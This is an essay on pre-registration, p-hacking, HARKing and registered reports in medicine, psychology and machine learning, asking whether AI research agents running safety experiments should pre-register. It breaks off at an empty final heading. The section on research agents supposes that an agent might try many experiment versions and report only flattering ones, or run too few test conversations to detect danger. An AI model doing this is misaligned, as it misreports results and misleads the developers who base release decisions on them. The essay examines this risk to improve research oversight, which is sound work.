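# Pre-registered hypotheses and decision-relevant predictions as a format for AI safety experiments

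## What is pre-registration, and why consider it for AI agents that do safety research?

Pre-registration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, with a timestamp, before its results exist. Researchers usually post the record to an independent online registry, so that anyone can later check whether the finished paper matches the plan. Medical journals require it for clinical trials, and many psychologists adopted it in the 2010s, after several well-known findings in their field failed to replicate. AI systems can now plan and run experiments too, including on whether other AI systems are safe, and it is an open question whether they should have to pre-register them.

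Researchers discussed pre-registration before registries existed. *Preregistration and Transparency*, a textbook chapter on statistical practice, quotes the psychologist David Bakan, who wondered in 1966 whether researchers should register their choice of statistical test before collecting data. A colleague had suggested that they mail themselves a letter, so that the postmark would prove when they had chosen the test. Pre-registering online is hardly more work. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) describe AsPredicted, a website they launched in 2015, which asks a researcher eight questions, including what the hypothesis is, how many observations there will be, and which ones the researcher will exclude. The site turns the answers into a one-page, time-stamped document.

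The timestamp matters because people don't reliably remember what they expected. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes prediction, which uses new data to test an idea, from "postdiction", which uses known data to produce one. It gives the example of a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five health outcomes, sees a benefit on one of them, and concludes that this outcome was the relevant one all along. The researcher can do this without lying, because hindsight makes the result look like something they would have predicted, and a vague prediction lets almost any result count as a success.

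### Some vocabulary

A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed before seeing the data. For example, a team writes down that a drug will lower blood pressure more than a placebo does, runs the trial, and makes only that comparison. An exploratory analysis searches the data for patterns that may suggest hypotheses, as when the same team looks through the finished trial's data for the age group in which the drug worked best. Most new ideas come from exploration, and pre-registration does not forbid it. Problems arise when someone presents an exploratory finding as a confirmatory one. *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*, a much-cited proposal from psychology, argues that only analyses planned in advance should be called "confirmatory", and that the common statistical tests are valid only for them.

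Those tests mostly rely on the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if there were no effect. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. Getting to a p-value takes many decisions about design, analysis and reporting. Many of these decisions have several defensible options, and this flexibility is called researcher degrees of freedom. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reviewed roughly 30 articles in one journal and found that researchers discarded reaction times as "too slow" at cut-offs ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, none of which is wrong. P-hacking means trying such options until one gives the wanted result and then reporting only that one. For example, a researcher whose ordinary two-sided test gives p = 0.08 may decide, after seeing it, that a one-sided test was appropriate,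 and report p = 0.04. A researcher who does this routinely will report a significant result 10% of the time when there is no effect, twice the stated rate of 5%.

Kerr (1998) defined HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if it had come before them. For example, a researcher HARKs if they find an effect only among left-handed participants and then write an introduction explaining why theory predicts that effect.

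Publication bias affects whole studies, because authors and journals publish positive results and leave negative ones unpublished. If twenty teams test a worthless drug and only the one that gets a positive result by chance publishes, the literature will contain a single, favourable study. The registered report is a paper format designed to address this problem. *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022) explains that reviewers judge the question and methods before the research takes place. The journal then commits to publishing the results, even if they are negative, provided the authors follow the plan.

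### What undisclosed choices do to an error rate

Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive (an apparent effect where there is none). Each analysis has a 95% chance of correctly coming up empty, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of at least one "significant" result is therefore

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

With five analyses the figure is 23%. With 200 it is a near certainty.

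If the researcher reports all 20 analyses, little harm follows, because readers can apply a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 needs p < 0.0025, and the chance of any false alarm falls to just under 5%. *Preregistration and Transparency* applies the correction to Daryl Bem's notorious 2011 experiments on seeing the future, in which participants guessed which of two curtains hid a picture. They beat chance on erotic pictures with p = 0.013, but because there were five categories of picture, the corrected threshold was 0.01 and the result was not significant.

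The correction requires an accurate count of the tests, which readers don't have when researchers don't disclose their searching. Nosek and colleagues point out that even a full list of the tests performed may not be enough. A researcher who looked at the data first may have run only one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different, and the list would not include that other test.

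The example of twenty independent tests is simplified. Analyses of the same data set overlap, so the chance of a false positive rises more slowly with each added analysis. Simmons and colleagues used simulations to measure how quickly ordinary choices by researchers raise that chance. They generated random data with no effect, analysed each sample in several ways, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant. They simulated 15,000 samples per scenario, each starting with two groups of 20 observations.

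| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one planned test | 5% (nominal) |
| Choose between two correlated outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or neither | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
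| The first two freedoms together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

The second row shows the overlap, since three independent tests would give 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%, rather than the simulated 9.5%. No single freedom raises the error rate to much more than double. But after all four ordinary decisions, a researcher is more likely than not to find a significant effect where none exists. The 60.7% assumes someone who uses every freedom every time, so it doesn't estimate how much published psychology is false. But the simulation also leaves out many common choices, such as which participants to exclude.

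Peeking at the data raises the false positive rate, even though it feels harmless. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests after each additional one, and stops when the result is significant or each group reaches 50 will have a false positive rate of 22%.

The same researchers then produced a false positive with real people. They asked University of Pennsylvania students to listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and reported that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). Everything in that report was true, but it omitted details that they printed alongside it in a fuller version. There were 34 students rather than 20, and a third group, which had listened to a children's song, was left out of the analysis. The team also checked the results after about every ten participants,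 and the effect appeared only after they adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

In 2011, Simmons and colleagues' remedy was for researchers to disclose every measure, condition and exclusion. By 2018 they were advocating pre-registration, arguing that a sceptic can always doubt a disclosure written afterwards. If the plan already names the father's age as a control, a sceptic can't object that it was added after the results were known.

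### Research agents and safety experiments

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and reports the results with little human help. A safety experiment tests how an AI system misbehaves, or tests a method meant to prevent misbehavior.

Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot refuses a harmful request at first but gives in when the user keeps asking. It asks a research agent to test whether extra training fixes this. The agent writes the harmful requests, holds 200 conversations with the original chatbot and 200 with the retrained one, and has another model judge whether the chatbot complied in each. It reports that compliance fell from 12% (24 conversations) to 7% (14 conversations). A standard two-sided test gives p of about 0.09, while a one-sided test gives 0.04. The agent could also reword the requests, let the simulated user ask five times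 instead of three, change the judge's instructions, or stop counting half-hearted answers as compliance, and a competent researcher could defend any of these choices.

The first reason to consider pre-registration for AI agents that do safety research is that trying another version of an experiment takes very little time or money. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes this point about human researchers who use language models as experimental subjects. Studies on people offer just as many design choices, but recruitment, payment and ethics review limit how many a researcher can try. Conventional machine-learning tests are cheap to rerun, but a fixed test set and a standard metric limit what a researcher can vary. Behavioural experiments on language models have neither limit. Each additional configuration takes "seconds and pennies", and the published paper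 doesn't show the ones that were abandoned.

To show what this permits, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring (the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimate towards it) in 2,430 configurations, varying the model, prompt, questions and treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. By selecting a few of them, a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and could even have made the result look robust by showing it in three different models.

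She studies experiments that people run on AI systems and has no data on experiments that AI systems run themselves. Her argument applies to those too, and is probably stronger there. When an experiment is easy to run, only time and patience limit human researchers, and using a research agent removes most of that limit. But only observing agents can show whether they in fact search for flattering results.

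The second reason is that a false positive may do more harm in safety research. While one about songs and birth dates embarrasses a journal, a developer might use the chatbot result to decide whether to release a model. If the 12% and the 7% came from a lucky choice of prompts, users would get a model with a safeguard that doesn't work.

### Slanted experiments and uninformative ones

Two different worries hide in the complaint that an experiment was pointless, and a cure for one need not touch the other.

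An experiment is slanted if somebody designed, analysed or reported it so as to confirm a hypothesis. Everything in the table above is an example, and so is a weak comparison. If the developer already runs a decent filter but the agent tests the extra training against a chatbot with no protection, the training will look good even though the statistics are correct. In safety work, an experiment can just as easily be slanted towards finding nothing. *Preregistration and Transparency* notes that researchers sometimes want a non-significant result and can get one by weakening the test. Say a model does something dangerous in 2% of conversations. An agent that holds 20 conversations will see no danger with probability 0.98^20, about 67%, and may report that the model passed. With 200 conversations, the chance of seeing no danger drops below 2%.

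Pre-registration directly targets slanted analysis and reporting. It does less to prevent slanted design, since a researcher can register a bad design and then follow it exactly. Nosek and colleagues mention a researcher who pre-registers a series of exclusion rules and plans to stop at the first that yields p < 0.05. Anyone who reads the plan can at least spot the trick, but the resulting p-value is still meaningless.

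An uninformative experiment changes no decision, whatever its result. Suppose the developer has already decided to ship the extra training because it is cheap and seems harmless. The agent then runs a flawless, unbiased study of whether the training reduces compliance. The developer will ship the training whatever the study finds, so there was no reason to run it for that decision. A biased experiment is dangerous when a decision does depend on its result.

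Registered reports partly address the problem of uninformative studies. Henderson and Chambers tell authors to explain how the study will be informative whichever way it comes out, and to include checks that the procedure worked, so that a negative result can't be blamed on a faulty set-up. In the chatbot case, such a check might confirm that the judging model detects compliance in conversations where a person has already found it. But "informative" here means informative about the research question, and a study can answer its question clearly without changing what anyone does. That is often fine, since basic research rarely changes decisions immediately, but it is harder to excuse in an experiment whose stated purpose was to inform a decision.

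The content of a pre-registration therefore matters as much as the act of registering. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, argues that "pre-registration" refers both to registering a prediction, which allows a theory to be shown wrong, and to registering an analysis plan, which limits false positives. Neither commits anyone to act on the result. That requires a decision rule, which states in advance what action will follow each possible result. For example, the chatbot's developer might write that the team will include the extra training in the release if compliance falls by at least five percentage points, and will otherwise drop the training and spend the money on a better filter.

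## What has pre-registration changed in medicine and psychology?

Medicine and psychology have used pre-registration long enough to provide evidence of what it changes, and that evidence supports some versions of the practice much better than others.

### How trials came to need a registry entry

In 1997 the US Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act, which created the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov and required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. According to *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), many major medical journals began to require advance registration as a condition of publication shortly after 2001. This gave researchers a reason to register even trials that the Act did not cover. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports that laws in numerous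 countries now require researchers to register their trials and name the outcomes beforehand.

A registry entry must include the trial's purpose, design, locations, recruitment status, eligibility criteria, and primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the one measurement used to decide whether the treatment worked. For example, researchers testing a heart drug might name deaths within five years as the primary outcome, and blood pressure and hospital admissions as secondary ones. If deaths stay the same but admissions fall, they can report the fall but can't present it as the primary outcome.

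Kaplan and Irvin looked at whether results changed once researchers had to commit like this. They collected 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. One trial in each group found harm, and the rest found no significant effect.

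In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers reported a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to pick the primary outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), which is about the old rate.

Still, Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the drop. Every later trial was registered before publication and no earlier trial was, so any other change around 2000 could explain the drop equally well. They had evidence against a few alternatives. Researchers compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods (60% and 64% of trials), so tougher comparisons don't explain the drop. Industry funding is unlikely to explain it either, because 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support, which should make success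 more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Either change could have reduced the number of successes.

Kaplan and Irvin count a trial as registered if its entry came before *publication*. Their tables show that 12 of the 25 registered trials first received funding before 1997, when the registry did not yet exist, so those researchers must have registered partway through. They may have chosen a primary outcome years earlier in a private protocol, in which case registration made their choice public but wasn't what made them choose.

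### When the paper doesn't match the plan

Registering outcomes does little good if researchers then report different ones. Goldacre and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the pre-trial protocol, or in the registry entry if they could find no such protocol. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials that allows researchers to change an outcome after a trial has begun if they disclose and explain the change in the paper. The team therefore counted only undeclared changes, and found them in 58 of the 67 trials (87%).

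That percentage includes small discrepancies as well as large ones. The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes that researchers had named in advance, but only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 outcomes that the authors had added without saying so, more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether any of this altered a trial's conclusion, but they cite a 2015 review of eight studies, in which switching outcomes favoured significant results in half the trials.

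The team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, within each journal's deadline and word limit.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
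| All five | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

The *BMJ* published its two letters only as online comments, but it issued a formal correction to one trial. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish letters. How well the *New England Journal* did depends heavily on the measure. Its papers reported nearly all their primary outcomes correctly, but 20 of its 22 trials still needed a letter because of problems with secondary and added outcomes.

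Some editors disputed that there was a problem. Those at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", and that a plan can turn out to be wrong. It can, but CONSORT already lets authors change a plan as long as they disclose the change. *JAMA*'s editors said that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for those who run the registries. Both *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* cited lack of space, which is hard to reconcile with five extra outcomes per paper. The *New England Journal* added that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan. Goldacre and colleagues had done this, and it took them one to seven hours per trial.

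The journals had a rule and in most cases a plan to check against, but they couldn't count on anyone to check.

### Positive results in psychology

Psychologists have tested pre-registration by counting how often results support researchers' hypotheses. If flexible analysis and selective publication inflate this rate, it should be lower in studies that avoid both.

Psychologists' hypotheses are supported much less often in registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist, than in ordinary papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

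Another comparison comes from parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers. *Registered reports*, an analysis of a journal in that field that tried the format early, found that 66 of 232 statistical tests (28%) were significant in the ordinary papers, against 11 of 131 (8%) in the registered reports. Most scientists think psychic powers don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. The rate was close to this in the registered reports and more than five times this in the ordinary papers.

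Pre-registration without early acceptance looks much less effective. Olmo van den Akker's team took 193 psychology studies that had earned a badge or prize for pre-registering, excluding registered reports, and paired each with an unregistered study from the same year that cited similar work. The share of positive results was 69% in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were slightly smaller in the pre-registered studies, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

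| Comparison | What the researchers counted | Positive with a plan | Positive in ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered reports in psychology (Scheel and colleagues) | First hypothesis in each paper | 44% | 96% |
| Registered reports in parapsychology | All statistical tests | 8% | 28% |
| Plain pre-registration in psychology (van den Akker) | All hypotheses with a result | 69% | 68% |

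The pre-registered studies were better in other ways. Researchers had calculated how many participants they needed in 55% of them, compared with 23% of the other studies, and the median sample was 216 people, compared with 116. Writing a plan may have made researchers think harder about the design, though there is no sign that it stopped them from p-hacking.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams counted. Their figures for ordinary papers, 96% and 68%, differ by more than differences between samples could plausibly explain. Scheel and colleagues counted one hypothesis per paper, usually one central to its argument. Van den Akker's team counted nearly every result in the ordinary papers, because those papers had no plan and the team couldn't tell which tests the authors cared about most. Authors can report a failed side hypothesis without much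 embarrassment, so counting many side hypotheses could hide a difference in the results for the main ones.

Selective publication explains more, because a researcher can follow a pre-registered plan faithfully, get a negative result, and find that no journal will publish it. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* (2024) cites figures showing that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, but only 48% of negative ones. Suppose psychologists run 100 pre-registered studies without p-hacking, and 44 come out positive, as in the registered reports. At the antidepressant rates, about 43 of the positive studies and 27 of the negative ones would be published. Readers would then see 62% positive results, not far from van den Akker's 69%.

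These researchers chose to pre-register, so self-selection may also explain some of the differences. They may have been more careful to begin with, and so might have recruited larger samples anyway. Researchers may also save registered reports for questions where a negative result would be interesting, such as whether a famous finding they doubt will hold up. Such studies would produce fewer positive results in any format.

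But self-selection can't explain the whole gap. A study's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers often aim for 80%. With that much power, only about 80% of results would be positive even if every hypothesis were true. In an earlier conference abstract, *Positive result rates in psychology*, Scheel notes that power in psychology is notoriously low, which makes a success rate above 90% even harder to explain. Differences in which questions people chose might explain a rise from 44% to 80%, but not to 96%, so some negative results in the ordinary literature must be going unpublished or being turned into positive ones before publication.

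The essay *scientific reform* describes a hypothetical experiment that could establish causation, with three groups of researchers, one of which would have to publish all its work as registered reports. Someone would then track which of the theories each group examined lasted. The essay concludes that nobody could run such a study, so causation is practically impossible to prove. That is probably right about the quality of science in general, but it is too pessimistic about narrower questions, such as whether authors drop hypotheses from their papers, which anyone can answer by comparing the plan with the paper.

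### What happens to the plan afterwards

When researchers compared psychology pre-registrations with the published articles, they found much the same thing as Goldacre's team had found in medicine. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 459 pre-registrations with the resulting articles. All the studies had earned a badge or a prize for pre-registering, and the badge's criteria included full disclosure of the planned results. Yet in 224 cases, 52% of those assessed, the article left out at least one registered hypothesis.

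Departing from a plan isn't misconduct. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Comparing dream to reality* that following a plan may be impossible and is not always desirable. An undisclosed change is a problem, though, because few readers will look up the original plan. Van den Akker's team handled a change properly in its comparison of the 193 pairs. After registering, the team realised that its planned way of counting was unfair to one side, so it changed the method, disclosed the change, and reported the results from both methods, which were practically identical.

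A plan can also be too vague to break. Suppose a psychologist registers "we will exclude participants who respond too slowly." Published cut-offs run from one second to five, as the previous section mentioned, so the psychologist can still try several and keep the one that gives the result they want. The finished paper will match the plan, but with a plan this vague, a match is easy to achieve and nearly worthless. In *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology* (2024), van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues call the missing quality "producibility", which is roughly whether a stranger could carry out the study from the plan alone. They assess it separately from consistency, which is whether the study matched the plan.

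### A retraction among the reformers

The most embarrassing failure involved some of pre-registration's best-known advocates. "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable", by John Protzko and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023. It described six years of work in which four laboratories made new discoveries and then repeated one another's studies. Its co-authors included Brian Nosek and Leif Nelson, whose arguments for pre-registration came up in the previous section.

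*The reforms are working*, a post by the Center for Open Science, the non-profit that Nosek directs, reports that effects in the repeat studies averaged 97% of their original size across 16 findings, compared with about 50% in earlier projects of this kind. By the authors' measure, 86% of the replications succeeded. They credited large samples, pre-registration, openness about methods, and confirmatory tests.

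Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the study's design couldn't support this claim. *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) quotes their argument that the study was observational. It had no comparison group of laboratories that worked without these practices, so the high rate might have had another cause, such as a choice of easy effects.

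*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* also examines the project's plans and reports that it originally set out to test something else. One of the researchers suspected that merely studying a phenomenon might make its effect shrink in later studies, a "decline effect" that would have had startling implications for physics as well as psychology. The laboratories pre-registered that hypothesis and found no support for it. The published article left most of this to its supplement and focused on replicability, using measures and analyses that the researchers said they had pre-registered but had not. The article praised pre-registration, which is meant to prevent HARKing, but its own change of focus looks a good deal like HARKing.

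The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, which lists a misstatement of the hypotheses the study was meant to test, the missing pre-registration, incomplete reporting, and the choice of outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, objected that the paper's headline claim required careful methods in the pilot studies as well as in the later tests. The authors said they had pre-registered the pilots, but she could find only a handful of those registrations. In an earlier post, *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), she had pointed out that the paper's measure of replicability differed from the usual definitions.

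The retraction removes a piece of evidence that pre-registration makes findings more reliable, but it doesn't show that pre-registration makes them less reliable. A commenter on Hullman's post also pointed out that plenty of papers with similar faults never get retracted. As a baseline, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a much larger project, tried to repeat findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 and succeeded for about 49% of the papers.

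Because the original plan was timestamped on a public website, two outsiders could prove, rather than just suspect, that the published story was not the planned one. But the timestamp alone did not stop the paper from passing peer review, even though, according to Hullman, two reviewers had complained at length about the missing details of the pilots.

### What seems to make the difference

Specific plans help, and detailed templates are an easy way to get them. Van den Akker found that researchers who filled in more comprehensive templates wrote plans that were more producible, meaning the study could more easily be run from the plan. A form that requires the exact exclusion rule and the exact test leaves less room for vague criteria like "too slowly" than a blank page does.

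Someone also has to compare the plan with the paper, and this should be part of their job. Goldacre's team showed that the work is feasible and fairly accurate, since they learned of only two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they identified. The work is also dull and slow, and the editors they wrote to often preferred to leave it to registries, authors or readers. Limited access to protocols made checking harder, because only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. A developer that has a research agent write a careful plan, then files it unread, would be making the same mistake as journals that don't check papers against their plans.

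Registered reports include both of these safeguards and add a promise to publish. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. Reviewers can send back a vague plan. Once the editor accepts a plan, the authors may make only minor changes, with permission, but they can add exploratory analyses at the end. Because publication is guaranteed, authors have much less to gain from a significant result.

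Some evidence suggests that registered reports produce better work. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and overall quality, and found them no less novel or creative. In half the pairs, the two papers shared a lead author or a journal, which partly addresses the worry that registered reports look better only because careful researchers choose the format. Van den Akker, who spent years working on plain pre-registration, concluded that registered reports may be the more promising of the two.

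Registered reports introduce all the safeguards at once, so it is unclear from the evidence how much each one contributes. The promise to publish probably accounts for much of the benefit, since the share of positive results barely changed under plain pre-registration, which lacks that promise. An experiment inside a company has no journal to make such a promise. The nearest equivalent would be for whoever commissions the experiment to agree, before it runs, to keep and circulate the result even if it is disappointing.

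## How has it fared in machine learning and AI safety research?

Machine-learning researchers began with the most demanding form of pre-registration, the registered report, which they tried at conference workshops. The first workshop, *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019), was part of a computer-vision conference. *Journals starting with prer*, an online index of vision papers, lists seven papers from it. A larger workshop followed in December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

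Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) wrote in *The pre-registration experiment* that they organised the second workshop because the field rewards researchers for beating the best score on a public benchmark. They said researchers therefore leave out their negative results, and other groups waste time repeating the same failures. Authors at the workshop had no results to show, so they had to argue from theory or earlier evidence that their experiment was worth running.

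PMLR published the finished papers in July 2021 in *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, a proceedings volume with 23 entries. The volume includes seven of the eight proposals presented as talks. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, who organised the next workshop, calls this pilot a success and reports that people asked them to repeat it.

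The second workshop went less well. Its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals, with results due by early May 2022. dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists three papers in the resulting volume. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, lost interest, or stopped when early results looked bad. A promise to publish removes the need for a positive result, but it doesn't ensure that teams finish. If those that drop out are mostly the ones with disappointing results, publication bias returns.

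### The argument in language processing

Natural language processing (NLP) researchers have debated pre-registration in more depth. For *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer searched the field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned pre-registration. Two of the four shared a plan of their own, and van Miltenburg co-wrote one of them.

They drafted questions for researchers to answer before an experiment, covering the hypotheses, the parameter settings, how the data will be split and how the results will be analysed. For error analysis, in which a researcher reads through a system's mistakes, the questions cover which kinds of error the researcher expects, how the outputs to read will be picked and how many people will judge them. Papers often print a few bad outputs beside some hand-picked good ones, and a sampling rule written in advance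 makes that harder.

The obvious objection to pre-registration is that researchers learn what to ask by looking at the data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who wrote that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses ahead of time. Van Miltenburg and colleagues propose that researchers explore first, then register a replication and run it on a new test set.

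Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, replied with a dialogue between Zeny, who favors preregistration, and Socart, who opposes it. One of Socart's better arguments is that language researchers mostly reuse public data sets, so they can look at the data, see which hypothesis it supports, and register that one. A medical researcher, by contrast, can register a trial before the first patient arrives. Requiring registration before data collection would limit each data set to one registered study. Zeny replies that the field would benefit from more new test sets anyway.

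This objection is weaker for experiments on the behaviour of AI models, because a researcher can generate new conversations after filing the plan. But the researcher could also have run a nearly identical experiment the day before and registered only what worked. When pilots take almost no time or money, a timestamp proves little more than that the plan is older than the reported data.

Socart also argues that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones, because a researcher can show that a technique can improve a system by finding one setting where it clearly does, but would have to try every setting to show that it can't. This is true of sweeping claims, but most registered hypotheses are narrower. If a developer registers the prediction that a particular kind of training will cut one chatbot's compliance by five points, and it doesn't, the developer has learned what it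 needed to know about that chatbot, even if the training works elsewhere.

Other arguments in the dialogue concern motives. A researcher might register an idea just to claim it, scaring off a rival who would have carried out the study. Registering a prediction could also make people more attached to it, and so more inclined to p-hack. Søgaard and colleagues offer no data on how often either happens. The psychology results in the previous section give the second worry little support, since the rate of positive results was about the same with and without a registered plan.

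Søgaard and colleagues propose pre-registration only where a false positive would be harmful. They conclude that a researcher building a hate-speech detector should take fewer risks than one sorting social media posts by topic. Reviewers could reject an unregistered confirmatory paper on a high-risk application, but authors could avoid the requirement by labelling their work exploratory.

They argue that everyone else need not pre-register because mistakes in language research do little harm and other researchers, working in the open, soon correct them. Neither is reliably true of safety experiments. A developer may test a safeguard privately, on a model that outsiders can't examine, and then release the model based on the result. By their own standard, then, confirmatory safety research should be pre-registered.

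### A protocol for predictive models

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes a pre-registration protocol and how people used it. A predictive model forecasts an outcome, such as whether a patient will return to hospital, without necessarily explaining it. Researchers usually divide their data into three sets. They fit candidate models to the training set, choose among them using the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new cases.

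This helps protect against p-hacking, but it leaves researchers free to choose the prediction task. An earlier study by some of the same authors tried to predict how often people would re-post a social media post. A model can be right nearly 100% of the time when predicting whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, mostly because so few posts do. If the task is to predict the number of re-posts, the model explains about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both could publish the first result as a success and never mention the second, without misusing the test set.

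The protocol therefore has two forms, which researchers fill in at different times.

| Form | When | What the researcher records | Example: predicting who survived the *Titanic* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before training any model | The question, the outcome, the features used to predict it, the data, the measure of success and the baselines | Hold back a random 20% of passengers for the test; compare the model with logistic regression, a simple standard method |
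| B | After validation, before the test | The final model, how the researcher trained it, any earlier use of the test data, and any changes to form A | A random forest (a combination of many decision trees); no earlier use of the test data; dropped sex and age as features |

Researchers don't have to pick a type of model until form B, since the middle stage is for trying several and doing so doesn't spoil the final test. Before form A, they can look at the data to find missing values or check the range of each variable, but not to see how the features relate to the outcome, because that would reveal which version of the problem is easiest.

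Hofman and colleagues tried the protocol on six PhD students in machine learning, in separate 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 survey of American high-school seniors. They could choose the outcome from 12 survey items and use 24 others as features. They received the training data beforehand with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could see how many seniors had given each answer but not which features went with which answers.

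Most of the students found form A easy to fill in but found it hard to be specific. The observers had to remind several to commit to particular variables and ways of handling the data. One wanted to register both a classification (sorting teenagers into categories) and a regression (predicting a number). Another considered filling in missing answers with either the mean or the most common value. Hofman and colleagues think several students would otherwise have tried both kinds of model and kept whichever did better in training.

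Another student registered the mean, came to prefer the most common value while training the model, and kept the mean because it was in the plan. This prevented a choice based on the results, though the most common value may have been the better method. Form B has a space for changes to the plan, which a different student used to disclose a scoring detail they had forgotten to put in form A.

The most worrying answers came in the interviews afterwards, when the observers asked what the students would do if the model did worse on the test set than expected. Three said they would investigate but leave the reported result alone. The other three described adjusting the model and testing it again, which would make the final score too optimistic unless they reported every attempt. They had just spent an hour using a protocol meant to prevent this, and two of the three had praised pre-registration.

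Five of the six students saw benefits, and four specifically mentioned that it would reduce machine learning's version of p-hacking. All six also saw obstacles:

- It takes time, and one student feared that it would limit creativity.
- The best measure of success may become clear only after some modelling.
- Some researchers normally spend a whole stage building features, between first looking at the data and training a model, and can't describe the outcome of that stage in advance.
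- Someone who has used a data set before, or read papers about it, can't honestly say how much that influenced the plan.
- A researcher could depart from the plan, or use different data from the data described, without anyone noticing.

One student worried that the protocol would have ruled out an earlier project on how language models behave, then realised while talking that the project had been exploratory and wouldn't have needed registering.

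The sessions are better evidence of where researchers can fool themselves than of how much the protocol helps, because there was no comparison group and the observers gave reminders that an online form would not. The sessions also left out the question about baselines, because the students didn't know the literature on the problem. This is unfortunate, since Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

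Jessica Hullman, who reviewed the retracted replication paper, co-wrote the protocol. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, she wrote that it would be dangerous to treat registering as a stamp of good science, because "it's still an honor system".

### What waiting costs

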